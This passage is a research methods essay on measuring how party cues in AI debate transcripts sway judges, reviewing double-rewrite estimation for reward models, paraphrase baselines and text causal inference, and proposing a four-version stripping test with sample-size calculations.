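The solution is to leave the original out of the comparison. GPT-4o first rewrites the text without the feature, then rewrites the result to put the feature back. Both versions have now been through the rewriter, so both should have clean spelling and smooth sentences. For texts that start with the feature, the estimate is

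> effect of the feature = average of [ R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) ]

Here y is the original text and Re is the rewriting step. The number after the comma is the instruction, 0 for "without the feature" and 1 for "with it". So Re(y, 0) is the text without the feature, and Re(Re(y, 0), 1) is that version with the feature restored. R is the score that the reward model gives to a text, and the average runs over all the texts that had the feature to begin with. (The full formula also passes the reward model the prompt that each text answers.)

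For texts that start without the feature, GPT-4o adds it and then removes it, and the estimate is the score with the feature minus the score after its removal. The effect for the whole collection is the average of the estimates for the two groups, weighted by the number of texts in each. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### The typo experiment

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed a feature whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which a reward model has no reason to care about. Then they added typos, but only to the reviews that did start with a vowel. In one review they garbled 30% of the words:

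| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr…" | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite: "Great to see some of my favorite stars…" | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite: "It was great to see some of my favorite stars…" | Yes | No | −5.6 |

GPT-4o also removed the review's typos when it removed the opening vowel. The typos had lowered the score by two points, so comparing the original with its rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which could be mistaken for the vowel's effect. Comparing the two rewrites gives zero.

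The same thing happened across the whole set. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further below zero. So did the naive estimate, which compares the average scores of reviews that start with a vowel and those that don't. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero throughout.

Another test measured the effect of a review's length on a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. This effect should be roughly zero. As the share of positive reviews that were long rose from half to all, the naive estimate closely tracked that share, and the single-rewrite estimate drifted further below zero. The double-rewrite estimate stayed the same.

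### Length on real reward models

Reber and colleagues measured several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length with two rewrites than with the naive comparison. The effects of complexity and helpfulness were also smaller, while the effect of sentiment was larger. They suggest that the bias toward long answers, which many people who work with reward models believe in, may be mostly an artefact of naive measurement. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to reduce the length bias of an earlier one, and by their measure it had improved less than it first seemed.

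They also print eight randomly chosen answers to everyday questions, with a reward model's score for each version. When each original is compared with its single rewrite, the longer version scores higher all eight times, by 0.019 on average, which is a large gap given that the originals score between 0.08 and 0.14. When the two rewrites are compared with each other, the longer version scores higher only five times, and its average lead is 0.002. The lead in the single-rewrite comparison is also much bigger for answers that started short (0.029) than for those that started long (0.009). This would be expected if GPT-4o's polish raises scores by itself, because the polished rewrite is the longer version when the original is short and the shorter version when the original is long. Eight answers prove little, but they help show why the estimate shrinks.

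### Two assumptions

The proof that the double rewrite works divides a text's score into two parts, one for the feature together with everything the rewriter leaves alone, and one for everything it might alter by accident:

> score = part from the feature and the fixed content + part from off-target features

Subtracting the score of the version without the feature from that of the restored version leaves the effect of the feature, plus the difference between the two off-target parts. That difference averages zero under two assumptions:

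- **The errors don't depend on direction.** The rewriter's accidental changes are the same, on average, whether it is removing the feature or restoring it.
- **The effects add.** An accidental change raises or lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present.

The rewriter's mistakes can vary, as long as they follow the same pattern in both directions. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, which show that the method can work but not that it always will.

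### Strip, then put back

In a debate, the feature is the set of identity cues. The first rewrite removes the cues to make a stripped transcript, and the second puts them back to make a restored one. The verdict replaces the score and equals 1 if the judge picks side A and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of judges who pick side A. For each group of judges, the corrected verdict gap is this share on the restored transcript minus the share on the stripped one.

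Suppose that stripping makes side A's speech duller, which costs it four points among all judges:

| Invented figures | Original | Stripped | Restored | Original minus stripped | Restored minus stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning judges picking side A | 80% | 70% | 76% | +10 | +6 |
| Right-leaning judges picking side A | 30% | 40% | 26% | −10 | −14 |
| Partisan split | 50 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

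Without the restored transcript, the cues seem to have moved each group by ten points. They actually moved left-leaning judges by six points and right-leaning judges by 14, and the rewriter's dull prose accounts for the difference.

The partisan split shrinks by 20 points either way, because a change that lowers side A's share equally in both groups cancels out when we subtract one group's share from the other's. So a researcher who cares only about the split can worry less about typos and dull prose than one who studies reward scores. Political transcripts by AI debaters also contain few typos. The dangerous off-target changes are those that the two groups value differently, such as the loss of a moral premise, and they are also the most likely to violate the assumptions.

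### Errors that depend on direction

A model told to strip identity cues from the speech for repealing the estate tax might delete the claim that people have a right to leave their children what they earned, because that sounds conservative. If the second rewrite restores "death tax" but not that claim, the correction works, because a claim missing from both versions can't explain the difference between them. But the comparison then measures the effect of "death tax" in a speech that has lost its main argument, which may differ from its effect in the original.

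When restoring the identity cues, the model could also add an argument that the original debater never made. If asked to make the speech sound Republican again, for example, it might add that Washington wastes the money it collects. That argument appears only in the restored version, so its persuasive effect doesn't cancel out in the comparison, and the researchers would count it as an effect of identity.

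GPT-4o made additions like this in the film-review and chatbot data. One chatbot had asked a user whether they wanted their clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square, and the data labelled this neutral question as negative. After two rewrites, the question described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". In another example, GPT-4o rewrote a statement that potatoes, okra and other vegetables are popular choices to say that they are unpopular, and then that they "offer unique and exciting options!" It could easily exaggerate the partisanship of a speech in the same way. Reber and colleagues looked through the rewrites for such cases and kept only datasets in which the feature was well defined. Partisanship would often fail that check, since many sentences in a political speech favour neither side.

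The method can also fail in the opposite way, when the second rewrite can't recover what the first one destroyed. GPT-4o rewrote a text about clock changes in British Columbia to be less helpful, then rewrote the result to be more helpful. The second rewrite began by thanking the reader "for sharing your thoughts on this matter". The score fell from 0.156 for the original to 0.112 for the first rewrite and 0.087 for the second. By the formula, restoring helpfulness lowered the score by 0.025, although the second rewrite plainly wasn't more helpful. The method therefore suits features that a rewriter can put back without having seen the original, such as the phrase "death tax", but not a detailed argument about inheritance.

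Sometimes the model will restore a different cue, such as "hard-working taxpayers" where the original had "death tax", without changing any argument. The result then applies to the partisan phrases this model tends to use. That is enough to learn whether partisan language sways judges in general, but not how much the cues in this transcript mattered.

An editor can avoid this by listing the phrases removed and swapping each back by hand. The two versions then differ only in those phrases, which satisfies the assumption about direction as nearly as any rewrite can. But restoring "death tax" also restores the claim it implies, no matter how many times anyone rewrites the speech.

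The assumption about direction also requires that the second rewrite not add to the errors of the first. If every rewrite shortens a speech by a tenth, a 200-word speech becomes 180 words after stripping and 162 after restoring. The restored version is then at a disadvantage if judges prefer longer speeches. Researchers should at least compare the length and the list of claims in the stripped and restored versions before collecting verdicts.

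### Effects that don't add

The assumption that the effects of cues and off-target changes add together is hard to meet with verdicts, because the share of judges picking a side can't go above 100%. If 96% of left-leaning judges already pick side A from the stripped transcript, restoring the cues can add at most four percentage points. Liu and colleagues avoided this limit by measuring effects in log-odds, but that helps only if the effects add on that scale.

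A cue's effect may also depend on the prose around it. A judge might take "death tax" as an ordinary person's expression in a rough speech and as a campaign slogan in a polished one. Both rewritten versions are polished, so comparing them would measure only the phrase's effect as a slogan. This matters less for AI debaters, whose speeches are usually already polished.

Judges might also rely more on party cues when an argument is weak. If stripping deletes the moral premise and the versions with and without "death tax" both lack it, the phrase could seem to matter more than it did in the complete speech. Researchers can test for this by adding and removing the party phrases in both the full speech and a copy without the premise, then comparing the effects.

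### A paraphrase as the baseline

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, correct for off-target changes without restoring anything. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence without changing the patient, it changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the first rate alone is not evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. When they applied this to an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect. The method did detect a clear gender bias in how models guess people's occupations from their biographies, so it can still find real effects.

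The share of answers that change is a poor measure for debates because it ignores direction. Suppose paraphrasing changes 15% of verdicts at random, and removing identity cues also changes 15%, all away from the judge's own party. The rates are equal, but only removing the cues produces a verdict gap. Yang and colleagues make a similar point and recommend a regression with a signed variable when researchers can predict the direction of an effect.

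A control paraphrase of a political debate keeps the party names and slogans. Like the stripped version, it goes through the rewriter only once, so errors don't build up. But stripping gives the model a reason to delete a moral premise that sounds conservative, which paraphrasing doesn't. The control paraphrase therefore corrects for the polish the rewriter adds but not for arguments lost in stripping. Restoring the cues and arguments to the stripped version can correct for both, but the model may add some that weren't in the original.

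*VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to calibrate model judges, distinguishes accidental changes to the content a judge should assess from those to irrelevant features. It proves a bound on the calibration error, but the bound grows in proportion to the combined size of both kinds of change, so it guarantees little when a rewriter drops whole arguments.

### Many texts instead of better rewrites

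Other researchers accept that texts will differ in several ways and try to separate the effects of those differences afterwards. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, study features such as the tone of a speech, which nobody can change without changing the words. They show that assigning texts to readers at random isn't enough, because it makes the groups of readers comparable while the texts can still differ in other ways.

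In one of their invented examples, negative campaign advertisements of one kind lower turnout by 5 points and those of another kind lower it by 11. The two kinds are equally common among all advertisements, so the true average effect is 8 points. But the first kind makes up three-quarters of the negative advertisements and a third of the rest. Comparing average turnout between negative and other advertisements gives a drop of 10.7 points, no matter how many people take part.

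The comparison is valid if the feature is unrelated to anything else in the text that affects the outcome, or if nothing else in the text affects it. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 29 survey experiments in two leading political science journals. In 66% of them, something else in the text might have varied along with the feature. In 97%, researchers used only one text per condition, so they couldn't know whether the result would hold for other texts. Fong and Grimmer recommend using many texts per condition, so that researchers can measure other features and adjust for them.

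This advice suits debates because AI debaters can produce hundreds of transcripts on dozens of subjects. It helps less with the phrase "death tax", because the method requires every other relevant feature to occur both with and without the cue, and the phrase always implies the same claim. Researchers could include speeches that state the claim openly without the phrase, and then adjust for the claim. Otherwise, they have to treat the claim as part of the cue and say so when they report the result.

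Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, estimate causal effects from existing texts without running an experiment. Suppose we want to know whether polite emails get quicker replies. We can't adjust for the whole text, because the text determines whether an email is polite, so no rude email has the same words as a polite one. Gui and Veitch train a model to predict the outcome from the text, once as if the email were polite and once as if it weren't. They then adjust only for those two predictions, which keep the information that matters for the outcome and discard what only reveals whether the email is polite.

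In complaints about American financial companies, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a reply within 15 days. After the adjustment, politeness made a timely reply 20 percentage points more likely. But in tests where the right answer was known, the method's 95% intervals contained it only 57% to 87% of the time.

Two of their assumptions would be hard to meet in a debate archive. One is that, given everything else in the text that matters, the feature could have been either present or absent. If AI debaters for repeal nearly always say "death tax", the archive has almost no speeches that make the same case without it. The other is that readers always perceive the feature the writer intended, but some judges won't know that "death tax" is associated with a party. Their main test also used 10,685 product reviews, and no comparable archive of political AI debates with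 human verdicts seems to exist.

Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, have a language model write texts or repeat existing ones word for word. They record the model's internal numbers as it produces each text and use them as a description of everything the text contains. A second model learns which parts of that description affect readers apart from the feature of interest. The first model must be one whose inner workings researchers can inspect, such as Meta's Llama 3. They applied the method to ratings of biographies of candidates for Congress and found that a military background raised a candidate's rating by 4.9 points out of 100 (95% interval 1.9 to 8.6). Gui and Veitch's method estimated the same effect at an implausible 45.7 points.

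AI debaters already write their speeches with language models, so the method would be easy to apply if those models were open. But it assumes that researchers could change the feature without changing anything else that affects the reader. When Imai and Nakamura simulated a case in which the feature overlapped with another topic, their estimates were poor too. The phrase "death tax" overlaps with the claim it implies in the same way.

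In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steer a model's internal features to generate texts that vary in a chosen respect, then adjust for other differences between the texts. The method in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) requires researchers to define the content to preserve and searches for changes only in the rest, so it has the same weakness as Liu and colleagues' content plan.

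Imai and Nakamura suggest one direct check of their assumption. A model or a person alters only the feature, and new readers rate the altered texts. If the assumption holds, the estimated effect should stay about the same. For a partisan speech, this check requires an edit that removes the cue without changing the argument.

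## A complete test on political AI debates

Rewriting a debate in several ways, each with different faults, measures the effect of its identity cues on judges better than comparing any single pair of versions. The design below is a proposal that combines parts researchers have tried separately on other material. The verdicts in its worked example are invented.

### Four versions of every debate

The test starts with debates on, say, 100 political questions. Side A always takes the position that left-leaning voters tend to favour. Both debaters write each round at the same time, as in the 2026 study of human and model judges by Carro and colleagues. Because neither speech answers the other within a round, researchers can show either side first without editing the text, and half the judges can see each order.

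Each debate has four versions:

- **Original:** the debaters' own words, with a party label above each speech.
- **Control paraphrase:** a language model rewrites both speeches but keeps the labels, party names and slogans.
- **Stripped:** the same model removes the party names and slogans, and the researchers delete the labels.
- **Restored:** the model puts the cues back into the stripped version, as in the double rewrite of Reber and colleagues, and the researchers put back the labels.

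When the model restores the cues, it can use a list of the phrases it removed, but not the original speech. With access to the original, it would probably copy back the clumsy sentences too, and the restored version would no longer be as polished as the stripped one.

Reber and colleagues say that finding good instructions takes several rounds of rewriting texts, reading the results and adjusting the prompt. In a debate test, researchers should do this on practice debates before seeing any verdicts. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the prompt until the verdicts moved the way they expected.

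This design measures the effect of identity cues in debates whose speakers already use them. Adding slogans to a debate between two plain speakers may have a different effect. In their work on reward models, Reber and colleagues found that a feature's effect can differ substantially between texts that have it and texts that lack it.

### Three estimates from one stripped version

Suppose that equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning judges give these verdicts:

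| Invented figures | Original | Control paraphrase | Stripped | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning judges picking side A | 80% | 78% | 70% | 76% |
| Right-leaning judges picking side A | 30% | 32% | 40% | 32% |
| Partisan split | 50 points | 46 points | 30 points | 44 points |

Subtracting the stripped version's split from each of the others gives three estimates of how much the cues widened the disagreement.

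| Stripped version compared with | Change in split | What the change includes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 − 30 = 20 points | The cues, any claims lost in stripping, and whatever else rewriting does to the two groups differently |
| Control paraphrase | 46 − 30 = 16 points | The cues and any claims lost in stripping |
| Restored | 44 − 30 = 14 points | The cues that the model could put back, the claims they imply, and any claims it added |

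The estimates of 20 and 16 differ because rewriting alone narrowed the split by four points. Perhaps the smoother prose made each side's case easier for its opponents to follow. But the paraphrasing model may also have toned down some of the partisan phrases it was told to keep. In that case the four points are part of the cues' effect, and 20 is closer to the truth. Having readers rate how partisan each version sounds could help decide between these explanations.

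The estimates of 16 and 14 differ because stripping removed something that restoring didn't bring back. This could be an argument, such as the moral premise about inheritance, or a cue that the model couldn't reinvent. Raters can check the stripped version against the list of claims. If every claim is there, the two-point difference probably comes from cues, and 16 is the better estimate. If a claim is missing, 14 is safer, because it comes from comparing two versions that both lack the claim.

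The estimates won't always come in this order, because a model that exaggerates the cues it restores could make the restored version's split the widest. Researchers should choose their main comparison before they collect verdicts, because they could otherwise easily report the most striking of the three estimates. The restored version is a natural choice when raters expect stripping to remove some claims from the speeches, and the paraphrase is otherwise.

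### How many judges

Comparing two versions takes four cells, because each of the two groups of judges reads each version. If a cell has n judges and a share p of them pick side A, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n. It is largest when p is 50%, where it equals 1/(4n). The change in the split adds and subtracts four such shares, and the variances add up:

> variance of the change in split ≤ 4 × 1/(4n) = 1/n
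>
> standard error ≤ 1/√n

For an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level, the change has to be about 2.8 standard errors. (A result needs 1.96 standard errors to be significant, and the other 0.84 makes it clear that bar four times out of five.) So the number of judges per cell is

> n = (2.8 ÷ change in split)²

For a change of 14 points, this gives (2.8 ÷ 0.14)² = 400 judges per cell.

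| Change in split to detect | Judges per cell | Judges for two versions | Judges for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 196 | 784 | 1,568 |
| 14 points | 400 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 8.6 points | 1,060 | 4,240 | 8,480 |
| 6 points | 2,180 | 8,720 | 17,440 |

The formula slightly overestimates the number of judges needed, because it assumes that every share is 50%. With the shares in the example, 340 judges per cell would be enough to detect the 14 points.

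Liu and colleagues found the 8.6-point shift in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* when they gave one debater a persuasive device. It measures one side's gain among all judges, while a change in the split combines the shifts of two groups. If partisan cues pulled each group 8.6 points toward its own side, the split would change by 17.2 points, and 265 judges per cell would be enough. If the cues moved each group by only 4.3 points, the test would need 1,060 judges per cell.

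The estimates of 20 and 14 differ by six points. A study with 400 judges per cell has a standard error of about five points, so it couldn't distinguish them. The correction is still worth making because it removes a known source of error, even when the study is too small to measure that error.

Measuring a change in a split takes many judges because the change is a difference between two differences. If we pooled the same judges to measure the overall verdict gap, the standard error would be half as large, so detecting a gap of a given number of points would take a quarter as many judges. For a fairly small effect in a laboratory study, *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* recommends 52 participants to compare two conditions that everyone goes through, but close to 200 to test whether the effect differs between two groups of people.

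Conventional labels for effect sizes can hide this problem. Carro and colleagues planned their study by assuming a "medium" interaction between the type of exchange and the judges' prior beliefs, and calculated that they needed at least 20 people per cell. For two groups and two versions, with verdicts near 50%, a medium effect by the same convention is a 50-point change in the split, enough to eliminate the entire split in the example. Researchers planning a stripping test should therefore calculate their sample size from the change in points they care about.

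Liu and colleagues paid each judge $4.50 for about 15 minutes. At that rate, 1,600 judges would cost $7,200 and 3,200 would cost $14,400, before bonuses and the recruitment platform's fee. Asking judges about their policy positions in an earlier survey could save some of that money. If those positions correlated 0.5 with the verdicts within each group, adjusting for them would cut the variance by a quarter, and 300 judges per cell would give the same precision as 400 without the adjustment. The survey should come days before the debate, so that judges don't start reading with their party in mind.

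### How many debates

The calculation so far treats verdicts as independent, but judges who read the same debate respond to the same speeches. Removing identity cues may shrink the split by 40 points in a debate full of slogans and not at all in a dry one. The result of a study with few debates therefore depends heavily on which debates it includes, however many judges it recruits.

Suppose that the change in the split averages 14 points but varies between debates with a standard deviation of 20. If every debate appears in both versions, the variance of the estimate, in squared percentage points, is roughly

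> 20² ÷ number of debates + 10,000 ÷ judges per cell

To detect 14 points with 80% power, the standard error has to be 5, so the variance can't exceed 25.

| Debates | Variance from the debates | Variance left for the judges | Judges needed per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 40 | 10 | 15 | 670 |
| 100 | 4 | 21 | 480 |

With 100 debates, about five judges per cell would read each debate, and the study would need 1,920 judges for two versions instead of 1,600. The standard deviation of 20 is a guess that a small pilot study could replace with an estimate.

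The same problem affects other fields. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most brain researchers would doubt a study that compared five very different people with five others, yet many accept equally small sets of pictures or words. Liu and colleagues planned a sensible five judges for each manipulated debate, but all 68 debates came from four detective stories. Their result could be quite different with four other stories.

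### One version per judge

Showing each judge both versions of a debate might save money by cancelling out the judge's own leanings, but the judge would remember the first version. Even for studies in which people classify pairs of similar music recordings, *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* recommends never playing a recording straight after its counterpart, so that listeners can't compare the two from memory. Spacing the versions out would help less with a debate, because a judge who had ruled on the farm couple and the billionaire's heir would recognise them a day later. The judge might then repeat the verdict for consistency, or notice that "death tax" has gone and guess the study's purpose.

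A judge could instead read several different debates, each in one version. This yields more verdicts per person, but a judge who has just read a debate with party labels may look for parties in the next one. Researchers could avoid this by giving each judge the same version of every debate, though several verdicts from one person contain less information than the same number from different people. Carro and colleagues had each person judge a single debate for this reason.

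Judges should also vote without talking to one another. When Carro and colleagues let small groups of people discuss a debate after reading it, the share of correct answers barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Panels of copies of one model did worse, because members in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer whether or not it was right. In a test of partisan cues, discussion would also mix the reactions of the two groups the researchers are comparing.

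### Judges who already believe something

Two studies sorted human and model judges by prior belief and then compared them. Both suggest that a model told to hold a belief is a poor substitute for a person who holds it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 of them as judges. Half had mainstream views on COVID-19, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. In each session, the judge read a claim, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, and said whether it was true. Then either two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, or a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. The judge could ask questions but couldn't check sources, and then judged the claim again.

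| Judges' accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The last column shows debate's lead over the single adviser, which was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics. The gain from debate itself was about seven points in both groups. About half of the lead among mainstream judges arose because the single adviser made them less accurate. Among sceptics, 2.7 of the 4.7 points were there before the exchange started, and the lead isn't statistically significant (p = 0.2). There is also no good evidence that debate's advantage differed between the groups (p = 0.13).

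The order of the sessions may also have favoured debate. All 68 judges worked with the single adviser first, and the researchers then invited back the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully for the debates. These judges had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments, although they were only slightly more accurate before the exchange (63.2% against 61.4%).

The researchers then had GPT-4o judge debates after giving it the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of a human judge. With these personas, its accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Human judges scored 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%. The researchers count this in favour of personas, since a supervisor should be accurate.

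A model that plays a sceptic but is right more often than the sceptic isn't imitating that person well, which is a reason for caution in a stripping test. After debates, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the human judge on 66.1% of claims with a persona and 67.9% without one, so the personas didn't bring its verdicts any closer to people's. Two judges with accuracies of 70.1% and 78.5% would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated.

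### When debate moves people but not models

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues found a larger difference between people and models. It covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Human judges first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example on whether anyone has achieved controlled fusion. They then answered a narrower question on the same topic, read a debate about it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the same procedure, except that the researchers wrote the general belief into its instructions.

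| Share choosing the true answer | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People with the true general belief | 62% | 70% |
| People with the false general belief | 20% | 44% |
| **Difference between the groups** | **42 points** | **26 points** |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the true general belief | 91% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with the false general belief | 13% | 8% |
| **Difference between the groups** | **78 points** | **85 points** |

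These differences work like a partisan split. Debate narrowed the difference among people by 16 points and widened it for Claude by seven.

The human sample was only 92 people, and neither group's improvement is significant by itself. The two groups' combined improvement is significant (p = 0.028), but their final accuracy of 57.6% isn't reliably better than guessing. The individual changes don't fit the idea that the debate confused people into choosing at random, which would also have raised a score that started below 50%. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched, compared with 4 of the 38 who started with the right one. People's accuracy didn't improve with a single adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

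According to the paper's title, weaker AI models don't correct their judgments through debate, but the results for models were mixed. Without instilled beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. With instilled beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1%. Carro and colleagues suggest that some models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain.

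They also see a problem in their own instructions, which told a model to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. These instructions conflict, and a model may have obeyed one half without weighing the debate. A stripping test with models told to be Republicans or Democrats would have the same problem, and its verdict gap could depend on how strongly the prompt emphasized loyalty.

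People are therefore the right judges for any claim about how partisans respond to AI debates. If a model will give the real verdicts, researchers should test it with the same instructions it will have in use. Model verdicts are easy to collect, and Carro and colleagues gathered more than 75,000 of them, against 507 from people. But a model often repeats its verdict when it rereads a transcript, so the precision of such a test depends mostly on the number of debates.

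Carro and colleagues left out politically polarised topics because these often have no correct answer. They write that such topics need other measures, such as bias and fairness, and that they plan a separate paper on them. The partisan split could be one of those measures.

### What each result would allow researchers to conclude

Besides the split, the test shows whether raters find the original claims in the stripped version and whether readers can still guess a speaker's party. These are the two checks from the estate-tax example. In the table, "guessable" means that the stripped speech reveals more about the speaker's party than its position and claims do.

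| Split shrinks? | Claims preserved? | Party still guessable? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The cues caused roughly this much of the split. The rest comes from values, prior beliefs, and what the position and claims reveal about party. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The cues matter, and the estimate is probably too low because some of them survived. |
| Yes | No | No | Cues or lost arguments could explain the change. The comparison with the restored version helps only if the same claims are missing from both. |
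| Yes | No | Yes | Rewriting changed the verdicts, but the test can't say why. The researchers need a better stripped version. |
| No | Yes | No | The cues had little effect on these judges, if the study was large enough to detect one. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The stripping may have failed. Judges could still be responding to the surviving cues. |
| No | No | No | Lost arguments may have hidden an effect of the cues. |
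| No | No | Yes | The test reveals nothing about identity. |

Justifying a "no" in the first column requires a large study. With 400 judges per cell, the 95% interval extends about ten points either side of the estimate, so a measured change of zero would be compatible with a real change of nine points. Ruling out a change of more than five points would take about 1,540 judges per cell.

Replacing a slogan like "death tax" always removes a claim too, so researchers could add a fifth version that removes only the labels and party names and keeps the slogans. It would need another 800 judges, at 400 per cell. If the split shrank in that version, lost arguments would be an unlikely explanation. But readers could still guess the party from the slogans, so the estimated effect of the identity cues would probably be too low.
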